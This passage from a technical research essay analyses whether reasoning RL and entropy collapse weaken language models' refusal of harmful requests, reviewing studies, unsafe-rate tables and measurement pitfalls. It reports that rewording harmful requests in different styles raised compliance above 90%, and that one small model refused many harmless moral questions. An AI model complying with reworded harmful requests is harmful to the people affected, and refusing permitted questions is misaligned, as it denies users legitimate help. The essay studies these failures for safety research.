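| DAPO-32B | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.61 |

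Token entropy rose in both models, while the entropy of their answers fell. For DAPO-32B, the spread of answers fell from the equivalent of five equally likely options to fewer than two. Someone tracking only token entropy would have concluded that these models were becoming more exploratory.

Token entropy and answer entropy both fell in three other models. The two measures can still rank models differently. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50), although both models started from the same checkpoint.

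Answer entropy is a closer analogue of mode entropy, since both ignore wording. But on maths, answer entropy tends to fall because the model gets more questions right (DAPO-32B's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%). Reasoning RL has no reward that would pull replies to harmful requests towards a single correct answer.

Questions that a model cannot solve are more useful here, because rising accuracy can't explain a fall in answer entropy on them. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared two small Qwen models with versions trained by reasoning RL. They grouped maths questions by how often the base model solved them in 256 attempts. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model never or almost never solved. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer.

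Groups with no correct response produce no update, so the narrowing on the hardest questions probably came from updates on easier ones, through shared parameters. Kim and colleagues also looked at the test questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts. After training, the model never solved 16.7% of them.

Label-free training gives further evidence that training on one maths problem affects answers to others. In another experiment from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a small Qwen model was trained separately on each of six problems that it mostly got wrong. Its most likely answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right, which the paper attributes to sharpening.

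This kind of transfer supports the sharpening view over a uniform shift towards answering only if it also occurs on harmful requests. Both studies used only maths problems, so they did not test this.

### Which uncertainty disappears

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* applies the chain rule to success and failure instead of refusing and answering. Let R be 1 if the checker accepts a response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of acceptance. Then

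H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y given R = 1) + (1 − p) H(Y given R = 0)

The three terms measure uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, variety among its successes and variety among its failures. Average token entropy is also a weighted average over successes and failures, but it lacks the first term, H(R).

Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models compared (two base models and ten trained versions of them). This held when the comparison used only questions with at least eight successes and eight failures, although the difference was within the margin of error for two models. Average entropy can therefore fall just because the model fails less often, even if its successful solutions remain as varied as before.

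The paper compared six training objectives on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The GTPO objective drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the models finished with 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, within a few points of ordinary GRPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the Clip-Cov objective ended with less entropy than KL-Cov but kept slightly more of the starting model's variety in valid solution strategies (96.0% against 94.8%).

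That difference is too small to mean much, since each objective had only one run. The retention percentages can also be misleading, because they compare the effective number of strategies before and after training, and that number can't fall below one. If a model started with an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, losing all variety would still count as 83% retention. GTPO's 83.7% at the smaller size might therefore be a modest loss or a nearly total one, depending on how many strategies the model started with.

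The paper tested Cui and colleagues' covariance formula between neighbouring checkpoints, using the actual change in the logits rather than assuming how the optimiser would change them. The formula predicted the direction of the change in token entropy in 42 of 44 cases, and the size fairly closely. This suggests that the poor fit in earlier tests came from the assumptions about the update rather than the underlying idea. Even so, predicting how much entropy changes doesn't show what the model has lost.

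### Steady entropy and less attention to the prompt

Average entropy has another blind spot, which matters more for refusal than for maths. A safe model has to respond differently to different requests, and within-prompt entropy doesn't measure that. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use the identity

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z given X)

where X is the input and Z is the reasoning that the model writes. H(Z given X) is the variety of reasoning on a single input, which ordinary entropy measures track. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. If it falls to zero while H(Z given X) stays high, the model writes varied text that would fit any input equally well. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

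Suppose half the prompts in a set are harmful. One model refuses each harmful prompt 95% of the time and each harmless one 5% of the time. Another refuses every prompt 5% of the time. Both have a mode entropy of 0.20 nats on each prompt, but the mutual information between prompt and mode is 0.49 nats for the selective model and zero for the other. If training turned the selective model into the indiscriminate one, the average within-prompt mode entropy would not change.

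To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues computed how likely the model was to produce each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it should be most likely under its own prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the input would pass this test only 1.6% of the time. They trained small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles, maths and other tasks, many of which took several turns. Mutual information fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

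A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and the tasks included no harmful requests. Reasoning can also become formulaic without making refusals less selective, because a model needs very little information from the prompt to distinguish a request for a soup recipe from a request for help making a nerve agent.

The proposed cause is more worrying for anyone trying to protect refusal by keeping entropy high. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by how much rewards varied across responses, and measured how much each term in the objective contributed to the gradient. As the variation fell, the reward term contributed less, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus contributed the same amount. On prompts where all responses score nearly alike, those two terms dominate the update and push towards varied text whether or not it suits the prompt. Changing their strength affected entropy more than mutual information.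 A flat entropy curve may therefore show only that the entropy bonus is working.

### Reading an entropy curve for refusal

Even a curve measured on harmful prompts would be easy to misread, because refusals have lower token entropy than harmful answers, as Shen and colleagues found. If their averages for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.48 and 1.16 nats, stay fixed and only the refusal share changes, the results are:

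| Refusal share | Average token entropy | Mode entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 0.33 |

Token entropy doubles as refusals disappear, so a serious loss of safety would look like the opposite of entropy collapse. If reasoning RL also made the wording of both refusals and compliant answers more uniform, the two effects could cancel and leave token entropy unchanged. Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they may write a long passage of reasoning before a one-line refusal.

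Mode entropy is the same at 90% refusal as at 10%, because it measures how consistently the model chooses between refusing and complying, regardless of which it chooses more often. A fall in mode entropy on harmful prompts would be good evidence that the model's behavior on them had narrowed, but researchers would also need the refusal rate to know whether the model had become safer.

An entropy curve from maths training can confirm that a run collapsed in the usual sense, and can be used to compare runs that collapsed with runs that didn't. But it can't show whether the model refuses more or less often, so a healthy-looking curve is no evidence that refusal is intact.

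Counting refusals directly is simpler and more informative than measuring mode entropy. In Larsen's samples at temperature 1.0, the most common label had an average share of 94.2%, so the average mode entropy was small, at most about 0.26 nats even with partial answers as a third mode. Larsen took 17,520 samples from each model. For a model that refuses about 90% of the time, that many samples from a single checkpoint would give the average refusal rate on those prompts to within about half a percentage point.

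## Refusal and harm measured before and after reasoning RL

*Beyond SFT* measured both refusal and entropy, but its training rewarded safe responses. No similar study of reasoning RL seems to exist, so the best substitute is to compare how models handle harmful requests before and after reasoning RL. These comparisons don't record entropy, and most report the unsafe rate, not the refusal rate. In chat models, the unsafe rate usually moves up or down by a few percentage points.

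### Reasoning RL on a base model

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They include a base model and five RL-Zero models, each named after the tasks it trained on. Every checkpoint answered 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 1,200 from another called AILuminate. It answered each request once, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer gave substantive harmful help. The unsafe rates were:

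| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Maths training lowered the unsafe rate on one benchmark and raised it on the other by about the same amount. If we treat the two models' answers as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points for SORRY-Bench and 4 for AILuminate, so neither change is clear. Code training clearly lowered the unsafe rate, but only on SORRY-Bench.

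Squeezing and sharpening both predict that a base model will refuse less often after RL-Zero training. If harmful answers replaced the lost refusals, the unsafe rate would rise, but the maths and code models show no consistent rise. Training could still have replaced refusals with useless replies without changing the unsafe rate, because the judge counts harmless rambling as safe.

Prompt format may also explain some of the difference between the base model and the RL-Zero models, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model raw text to complete and the RL-Zero models chat-formatted prompts. Comparing the RL-Zero models with one another mostly avoids this problem. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% after instruction-following training to 55.7% after general training. All five went through RL, so the choice of tasks and rewards seems to matter much more than RL itself.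 Differences in entropy could account for some of that gap, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Reasoning RL on a safety-tuned model

OLMo 3 also has two chat branches, Instruct and Think. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RL. Latif and colleagues tested the checkpoint after each stage:

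| Branch | Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct | DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct | RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think | Fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think | DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think | RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both benchmarks. RL then lowered it in three of the four comparisons. The exception, a rise of 0.9 points for the Instruct branch on AILuminate, is probably noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the fine-tuned Instruct model twice with the same settings, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other.

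The fall in harmful answers in the Think branch is less likely to be noise. The number of SORRY-Bench requests that got a harmful answer dropped from 53 to 33, and the number on AILuminate from about 218 to 184. If reasoning RL strongly suppressed refusal, we would expect both numbers to rise.

Greedy decoding makes sharpening a less convincing explanation for the fall in harmful answers, even though these were already in the minority and became rarer, as expected under sharpening. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so sharpening of that kind would leave every greedy answer unchanged. Sharpening over whole responses could still change the most likely first token, and so could a reward unrelated to entropy.

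The RL stage may also have included more than maths and code. Among the RL-Zero models, training on instruction following was associated with a much lower unsafe rate than training on maths. If the Think branch was trained on instruction following during RL, that alone might explain the improvement. Latif and colleagues also warn that the two branches differ in data and objectives, so the gap between Think and Instruct does not measure the effect of reasoning on safety.

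These appear to be the same lineages in which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that RL made Think's responses more varied on most tasks and Instruct's less varied. If they are, the unsafe rate fell more clearly in the branch whose responses became more varied, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if lower entropy strengthened refusal. This is only weak evidence, because there are just two branches and variety was measured on ordinary tasks.

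Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, compared the same three stages in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and used a classifier to measure refusals directly. The model complied with harmful requests less often after RL with verifiable rewards than after DPO. They measured this only with prompts that contained examples of harmful compliance, so the result may not apply to ordinary requests.

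### Six Qwen models trained on maths or code

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct test of reasoning RL on maths and code, comparing six RL-trained Qwen models with their starting models. Every model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, and a classifier from the HarmBench project labelled each response as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, it rose by 24.8 points.

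Cho and colleagues conclude that reasoning RL maintains safety. Their statistical test measures only whether harm increased on average, so it can't detect increases in some models if larger decreases in others offset them. The results for individual models look quite different from the average. The middle columns of the table below show the harmful share on I-BeaverTails, which supplies 1,000 of the prompts. The last column combines all five datasets, weighted by number of prompts.

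| Starting model | RL training | Before | After | Change over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Maths, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 points |
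| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 points |

The average of the last column is −3.3 points, almost exactly the published figure. Both decreases come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised maths model that gave harmful help on most of the I-BeaverTails prompts before training. Without those two runs, the average change is +2.4 points. The harmful share rose in all three runs that started from a chat model, although the rise after code training was tiny.

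The increase in harmful responses from the 32-billion-parameter model is the most worrying, because that model was the safest at the start. Its 5.8-point rise on I-BeaverTails is nearly four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. However, the number of harmful responses barely changed across the other four datasets, which have 418 prompts in total. The 2.8-point rise in the 7-billion-parameter chat model after maths training could be chance.

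### How the Qwen results fit the three views

The harmful share fell a lot in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs. A uniform shift towards answering should have raised it in every model, unless the extra answers were useless.

Sharpening does no better, since all six models moved against its prediction on I-BeaverTails. The rate of harmful help fell in both runs of the model that started above 50%, and rose in the models that started below 50%. This doesn't decisively refute sharpening, because a model that starts with an average rate of 10% might give harmful help most of the time on a few prompts, and sharpening would make it more harmful on those. But it would be odd for this to happen in every model.

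The view that refusal stays the same fits the chat models best, since most of their changes are small, but it doesn't explain the large decreases in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Those decreases may have little to do with refusal. Cho and colleagues also used a second model to score harmfulness from 0 to 4. After REINFORCE++ training, the average score on I-BeaverTails fell only from 2.90 to 2.76, while the share of responses that the classifier labelled harmful fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. The classifier's instructions exclude vague or very short responses from the harmful label. The trained model may therefore have kept engaging with harmful requests but given less usable help, which would lower the unsafe rate without more refusals.

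### How much the chat models learned

Both maths-trained chat models learned very little maths. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 95.5% to 95.6% on grade-school problems and from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH-500. The 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on both. Each did better on the 2024 AIME, but only by one problem out of 30 for the larger model and two for the smaller one. Cho and colleagues say they stopped training early but don't give the number of steps.

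The runs with large gains on maths started from models without safety tuning. GRPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.6% to 80.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So none of the maths runs covers the case we need to know about, in which a model that usually refuses is trained until its reasoning improves greatly. If entropy collapse damages refusal, these chat models may not have trained for long enough to show it.

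This also makes the contrast with supervised fine-tuning less impressive. The two fine-tuned models started from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model and reached 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME, compared with 16.7% after RL. Their reasoning changed far more, so it isn't surprising that their other behavior did too. Still, harm didn't simply increase with reasoning ability. The model that scored 60.0% on AIME gave harmful responses to 27.5% of the I-BeaverTails prompts, while the one that scored 53.3% did so for 50.3%.

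### A fixed opening

In Cho and colleagues' safety tests, every response had to begin with "Let's think step by step". The model therefore can't open with its usual apology, though it can still refuse later. This requirement probably makes refusal less likely both before and after training, so the absolute rates may overstate how harmful these models are in ordinary use.

The opening phrase could also affect the comparison, because Cho and colleagues used the same one during maths training, where a worked solution always earned a higher reward than a refusal. The model may have learned to follow that phrase with an attempt at the task. If so, some of the rise in harmful responses could disappear when a user sends the same request without the phrase.

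The trained 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness scores changed when it was tested with a blank opening. No such test is reported for the model it started from, so we can't tell whether the increase would still appear without the opening phrase.

### Refusal of harmless questions

Kini and colleagues report an apparently large effect in the other direction. On short moral questions that a model ought to answer, the average refusal rate was 0.52% for instruction-tuned models and 15.77% for GRPO-trained ones.

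Nearly all of that increase comes from one small model. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview refused 46.40% of the questions, while the other two models in the GRPO group refused 0.20% and 0.70%. One of those two is just Qwen3-4B with thinking mode switched on. The averages also cover different models, three in the GRPO group and five in the baseline.

DeepScaleR's refusals probably predate its RL training. It appears to have started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model and refused 49.80% of the same questions. If so, RL lowered the refusal rate by about 3 points. The two models also score nearly the same on a test of toxic text, at 23.6 and 23.3, compared with 11.9 for the chat model that Kini and colleagues use as the baseline.

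These were probably not refusals in the usual sense either. The prompt asked for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong", and one fine-tuned model's refusal rate was 100% with no worked examples and 0% with five. If the metric counts any reply without a usable verdict as a refusal, the examples could easily have caused this drop by showing the model the expected format. It would be strange for a model that was refusing out of caution to change this much.

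Refusal of questions about events after the models' training data ended fell from 24.52% to 16.66%, while refusal of moral questions rose. Together, these results are evidence against a uniform shift towards answering, unless the rise comes from distillation or formatting. In that case, only the fall would need explaining, and a uniform shift could explain it. Distillation or formatting may also account for the fall, since it too is an average over models with different histories.

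Kini and colleagues also tested models on harmful requests. The safety score dropped from 80% to 20%, but the test compared chat models with distilled ones and included no GRPO-trained model.

### More harmful answers from the same weights

A model's unsafe rate can change without any training. Qwen3 models can be set to reason before answering or to answer directly, so Latif and colleagues compared the two modes with the same weights. The first pair of columns gives the unsafe rate on AILuminate and SORRY-Bench combined. The second pair gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the benchmark's own judge counted as fulfilled.

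| Size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Fulfilled, thinking off | Fulfilled, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 58.6% |

Turning on thinking raised both measures at every model size, although the 1.7-point rise in the largest model's unsafe rate could be due to chance. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the unsafe rate rose by 9.1 points, more than any increase Cho and colleagues found in an RL-trained model across all their prompts.

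These figures cover only final answers. A model may reveal harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, the increases ranged from 5.2 points in the largest model to 13.4 in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Longer reasoning could also explain any rise in harm after reasoning RL. Training often makes a model reason at greater length, as Lin and colleagues saw within ten steps of GRPO. If reasoning before an answer makes refusal less likely, the unsafe rate could rise even in a run that kept entropy high. Switching reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models doesn't prove that RL works this way, because they had already learned both modes. But a before-and-after study that lets the amount of reasoning change can't show that entropy caused the result.

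### Damage from earlier stages

Finished reasoning models have usually gone through other training stages besides RL, and those stages can increase harmful answers more than RL does. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the AILuminate requests, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the chat model Kini and colleagues pair it with. The distilled model learned its reasoning by imitating a stronger model, so its own RL can't explain the higher rate.

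VibeThinker-3B is a less extreme case. Its developers combined several techniques to improve the reasoning of a Qwen model. Latif and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts and found harmful final answers in 12.3% of cases for the Qwen model and 16.6% for VibeThinker. Repeated sampling makes this one of the better measurements available, but the difference reflects the combined effect of all the techniques, and how much of it is due to RL is unknown.

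The cleanest comparison starts from the checkpoint immediately before RL, as in the OLMo stages and Cho and colleagues' pairs. Researchers who instead compare an ordinary chat model with a finished reasoning model will tend to attribute damage from distillation or fine-tuning to RL.

### Disagreement between judges

The choice of judge can change which model appears more harmful. On SORRY-Bench, Claude rated 25.7% of answers from OLMo's code-trained RL-Zero model as harmful, compared with 35.1% from the maths-trained one. The benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, reversed the order, rating 47.3% of requests as fulfilled by the code-trained model and 44.1% by the maths-trained one.

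The two judges disagreed even more when Latif and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of the fine-tuned Instruct model. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.3, the share of SORRY-Bench responses that Claude judged unsafe rose from 3.4% to 8.3%, while the share of requests that the other judge counted as fulfilled fell from 15.6% to 5.7%. Whether a higher temperature appeared to make the model more or less safe therefore depended on the judge.

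The judges measure somewhat different things, so their absolute rates needn't match. Using the same judge before and after RL removes any constant bias. But RL also changes the length and style of responses, which may affect a judge's ratings as well as the harm does. Results are therefore more trustworthy when two judges agree. The improvement in OLMo's Think branch appears under two judges, since the share of requests fulfilled also fell after RL, from 46.3% to 34.6%.

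### One greedy answer per prompt

Latif and colleagues' results for the OLMo and Qwen3 models come from a single greedy answer per prompt, which can miss large changes in how often a model would refuse under ordinary sampling. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and training lowers the probability of refusal on some prompt from 90% to 60%. The greedy response is still a refusal, but someone who sends the request repeatedly will get an answer 40% of the time instead of 10%.

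A greedy benchmark would miss part of a uniform shift for the same reason. If training lowers the log-odds of refusing by one nat, the greedy response changes only on prompts where the probability of refusal started between 50% and 73%. On prompts that started at 90%, the model would become more than twice as likely to answer, but the benchmark would show no change. Greedy tests can also exaggerate a shift, because a drop in refusal probability from 51% to 49% turns a refusal into an answer.

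Greedy decoding doesn't always give repeatable results. Latif and colleagues used GRPO with a safety reward to try to repair VibeThinker-3B, then evaluated the result twice with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. The unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in the other. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the difference was only 0.2 points. Most of the changes reported for chat models after reasoning RL are smaller than this 8.5-point swing, although the two greedy evaluations used fewer prompts than the main benchmarks.

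### Missing and incoherent answers

Broken responses usually count as safe in these tests. The rubric Latif and colleagues used for the repaired models labels a response safe if it contains no substantive harmful content, even if it reaches its length limit before getting to the point.

VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer for only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were harmful. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower its unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more requests. Latif and colleagues leave missing answers out of the calculation, which could skew the rate if the requests that a model fails to finish are not typical.

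Reasoning RL could bias the safety measurement in either direction. If it lengthens the reasoning so much that more responses hit the token limit before finishing, the model will seem safer than it is. It could also teach a rambling base model to finish its answers, which may make harmful answers more common even though the model refuses as often as before. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately would distinguish these cases.

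### Plain requests

Most of these benchmarks ask for harmful help directly, and a model's refusal rate on direct requests is a poor measure of whether it still refuses when they are reworded. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles without changing what they asked for. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the style that most increased its compliance. Qwen3 models of every size fulfilled at least 92% in the style most effective against them, with thinking on or off.

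Reasoning RL might therefore weaken refusal mainly on reworded or ambiguous requests, where a shift towards answering could change the most responses. Cho and colleagues' datasets and the OLMo stage comparisons would largely miss that effect. A benchmark of the most effective rewordings would also show no change, because the model nearly always answers those requests even before training.

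## What entropy-preserving methods do to safety

No published study appears to vary an entropy-preserving method under maths-only rewards and then measure refusal. But the methods are well documented, so we can work out what each one does to a refusal that the model never samples on a maths problem. None of them rewards refusing. At best they slow the concentration of probability on maths answers, which would help preserve refusal of harmful requests only if that concentration weakens it.

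### A higher upper clipping bound

GRPO usually clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at an upper bound of 1.2. This bound only matters for rewarded tokens that start below a probability of about 0.83, since a more likely token's probability can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first 10 steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens. The upper bound therefore mainly limits probability increases for unlikely tokens in correct responses, and those increases raise entropy.

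Clip-Higher, from the DAPO recipe, raises the upper ε from 0.20 to 0.28. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.010 can then reach 0.0128, rather than 0.012, before clipping stops the increase. Jin and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. Entropy ended at 0.539 nats, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO and 0.366 before training.

Clip-Higher does not directly help preserve refusals. A refusal that the model doesn't sample has no probability ratio to clip, and a sampled refusal has a negative advantage, so the upper bound doesn't apply. Clip-Higher helps rare tokens in correct solutions, and some of the probability they gain could come from refusals.

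### The lower bound, and a confusion over names

With the usual ε of 0.20, the lower clipping bound ends the penalty on a token once its probability has fallen to 0.80 of its sampled value. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.047 with a tighter bound of 0.88 and 0.016 with a looser bound of 0.72.

Tightening the lower bound is the only clipping change that could protect a refusal directly. If the model refused a maths problem, the penalty would stop lowering the refusal's probability after a 12% fall instead of 20%. But this would rarely help, because the model would almost never sample a refusal with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

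The title of Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, seems to contradict these results. The disagreement is only about names. For Park and colleagues, "clip-high" is the event in which the upper bound cuts off a rewarded token, and raising the bound makes that event rarer. The names that Jin and colleagues use mostly describe where the bound moves:

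| Change to the bound | Name in Jin and colleagues | Clipping events | Entropy, compared with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, from 1.20 to 1.28 | Clip-Higher | Fewer clip-high events | Higher |
| Lower, from 0.80 to 0.72 | Clip-Lower | Fewer clip-low events | Lower |
| Lower, from 0.80 to 0.88 | Clip-Tighter | More clip-low events | Higher |

Park and colleagues also isolated the effect of each type of clipping event. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model one update, copied the model and its optimiser state, and applied the same second update to each copy with different clipping. Clip-low events raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats, and clip-high events lowered it by about 0.0016. Ordinary symmetric clipping lowered entropy by roughly 0.0009 nats in a single update. Their proof that clip-low events raise entropy and clip-high events lower it assumes that one token holds nearly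 all the probability at each position. In a similar model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps.

Clipping lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. Park and colleagues saw this in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a similar effect in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and argue that lower entropy alone does not make a model more accurate. Training with random rewards on maths prompts would be a good control experiment for refusal, because it can collapse entropy without rewarding answers over refusals. If the model then refused fewer harmful requests, a reward for answering couldn't be the cause.

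With real rewards, clipping accounts for only part of the fall in entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper bound, entropy still fell, though more slowly.

### Holding back the tokens that lower entropy most

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that target the few tokens with very high covariance between likelihood and advantage. Clip-Cov sets the gradient to zero for a small subset of these tokens, while KL-Cov keeps the gradient and adds a KL penalty on them. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy ended at 0.209 with Clip-Cov and 0.197 with KL-Cov.

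The choice of tokens affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues, as a control, zeroed the gradients of random tokens with positive advantage, in the same proportion as Clip-Cov, entropy ended at only 0.058. Accuracy was almost identical under the two methods, at 44.9% and 45.0%.

Both methods slow the growth of tokens that already dominate, which should leave more probability for everything else, including refusals. But neither method favours refusals over other less likely outputs, such as misspellings. The penalty in KL-Cov applies to tokens in maths solutions, so despite its name it does not tie the model to its earlier behaviour on harmful requests.

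### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where H is policy entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. Choosing α is hard. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training. The adaptive version adjusts α during training, raising it a little after each step with entropy below the target and lowering it otherwise.

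Unlike clipping, the bonus acts on every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the model sampled it. Its gradient on a token's logit is

∂H/∂z_a = −p_a (log p_a + H)

An entropy bonus raises the logits of rare tokens, meaning those whose surprise (negative log probability) exceeds the entropy. It could therefore raise the probability of a refusal that never appears in training.

In the toy model of response modes, when the correct answer has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the reward shrinks the probability of a very rare refusal at a rate of 0.048. The bonus increases it at a rate of 0.019α, so the coefficient α would have to be about 2.5 to cancel the loss. Later in training, when the correct answer has probability 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, α would have to be about 0.34. Real bonuses act on tokens rather than whole modes, so these values of α are only a rough guide, but they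 are hundreds of times larger than the coefficients in use. The bonus would also multiply the probability of every other very rare response, including gibberish, by the same factor.

Some methods that use entropy don't preserve it. One variant gives larger advantages to high-entropy tokens to encourage exploration, but in the comparison by Jin and colleagues its entropy ended at 0.017, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. Hao and colleagues explain that updates to high-entropy tokens change entropy the most, so enlarging those updates speeds up any existing trend in entropy, including a decline.

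### Giving correct answers less weight

Tokens with positive advantage cause most of the collapse, so Jin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss on those tokens by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The most successful variant lowers λ by 0.05 after each step with entropy below 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 otherwise. It ended with an entropy of 0.187 and had the highest average maths accuracy, 45.7%.

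This looks promising for refusal, because rewarding a sampled token takes probability from the tokens that the model didn't sample, while penalising one gives probability back. In the toy model, however, reweighting only slows the loss:

| Starting probabilities | Rate of change of log p_ref, λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.6, one wrong answer at 0.4 | −0.048 | −0.029 |
| Correct 0.3, seven wrong answers at 0.1 each | −0.042 | −0.013 |

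Even when training only penalises wrong answers, most of the probability those answers lose goes to responses that are already common. A very rare refusal gets almost none of it, and its share still falls.

### Does preserved entropy protect other behaviour?

Although these experiments did not measure refusal, they included IF-Eval, the instruction-following benchmark, which the maths training never covered. Jin and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt. If keeping entropy high on maths protected unrelated behaviour, the methods that kept it high should also have preserved more of the model's ability to satisfy an instruction at least once:

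| Method | Final entropy | Average maths accuracy | IF-Eval, satisfied at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 66.2% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 69.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 69.8% |
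| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 66.1% |

None of the entropy-preserving methods protected instruction following better than ordinary GRPO. Clip-Higher ended with 30 times the entropy of ordinary GRPO and lost about 4 points more on IF-Eval. The smaller gaps could be noise, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed few instructions to begin with. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer to the models that matter for refusal, ordinary GRPO and entropy-guided reweighting both scored 94.8%, down from 96.2%, even though their final entropies were 0.038 and 0.195, respectively.

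This evidence is indirect, because following an instruction is not the same as refusing a request. Still, it counts against the idea that preventing entropy collapse in maths training will preserve behaviour elsewhere. The methods seem to help on maths. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping bound, the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed.

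### A KL penalty on harmful prompts

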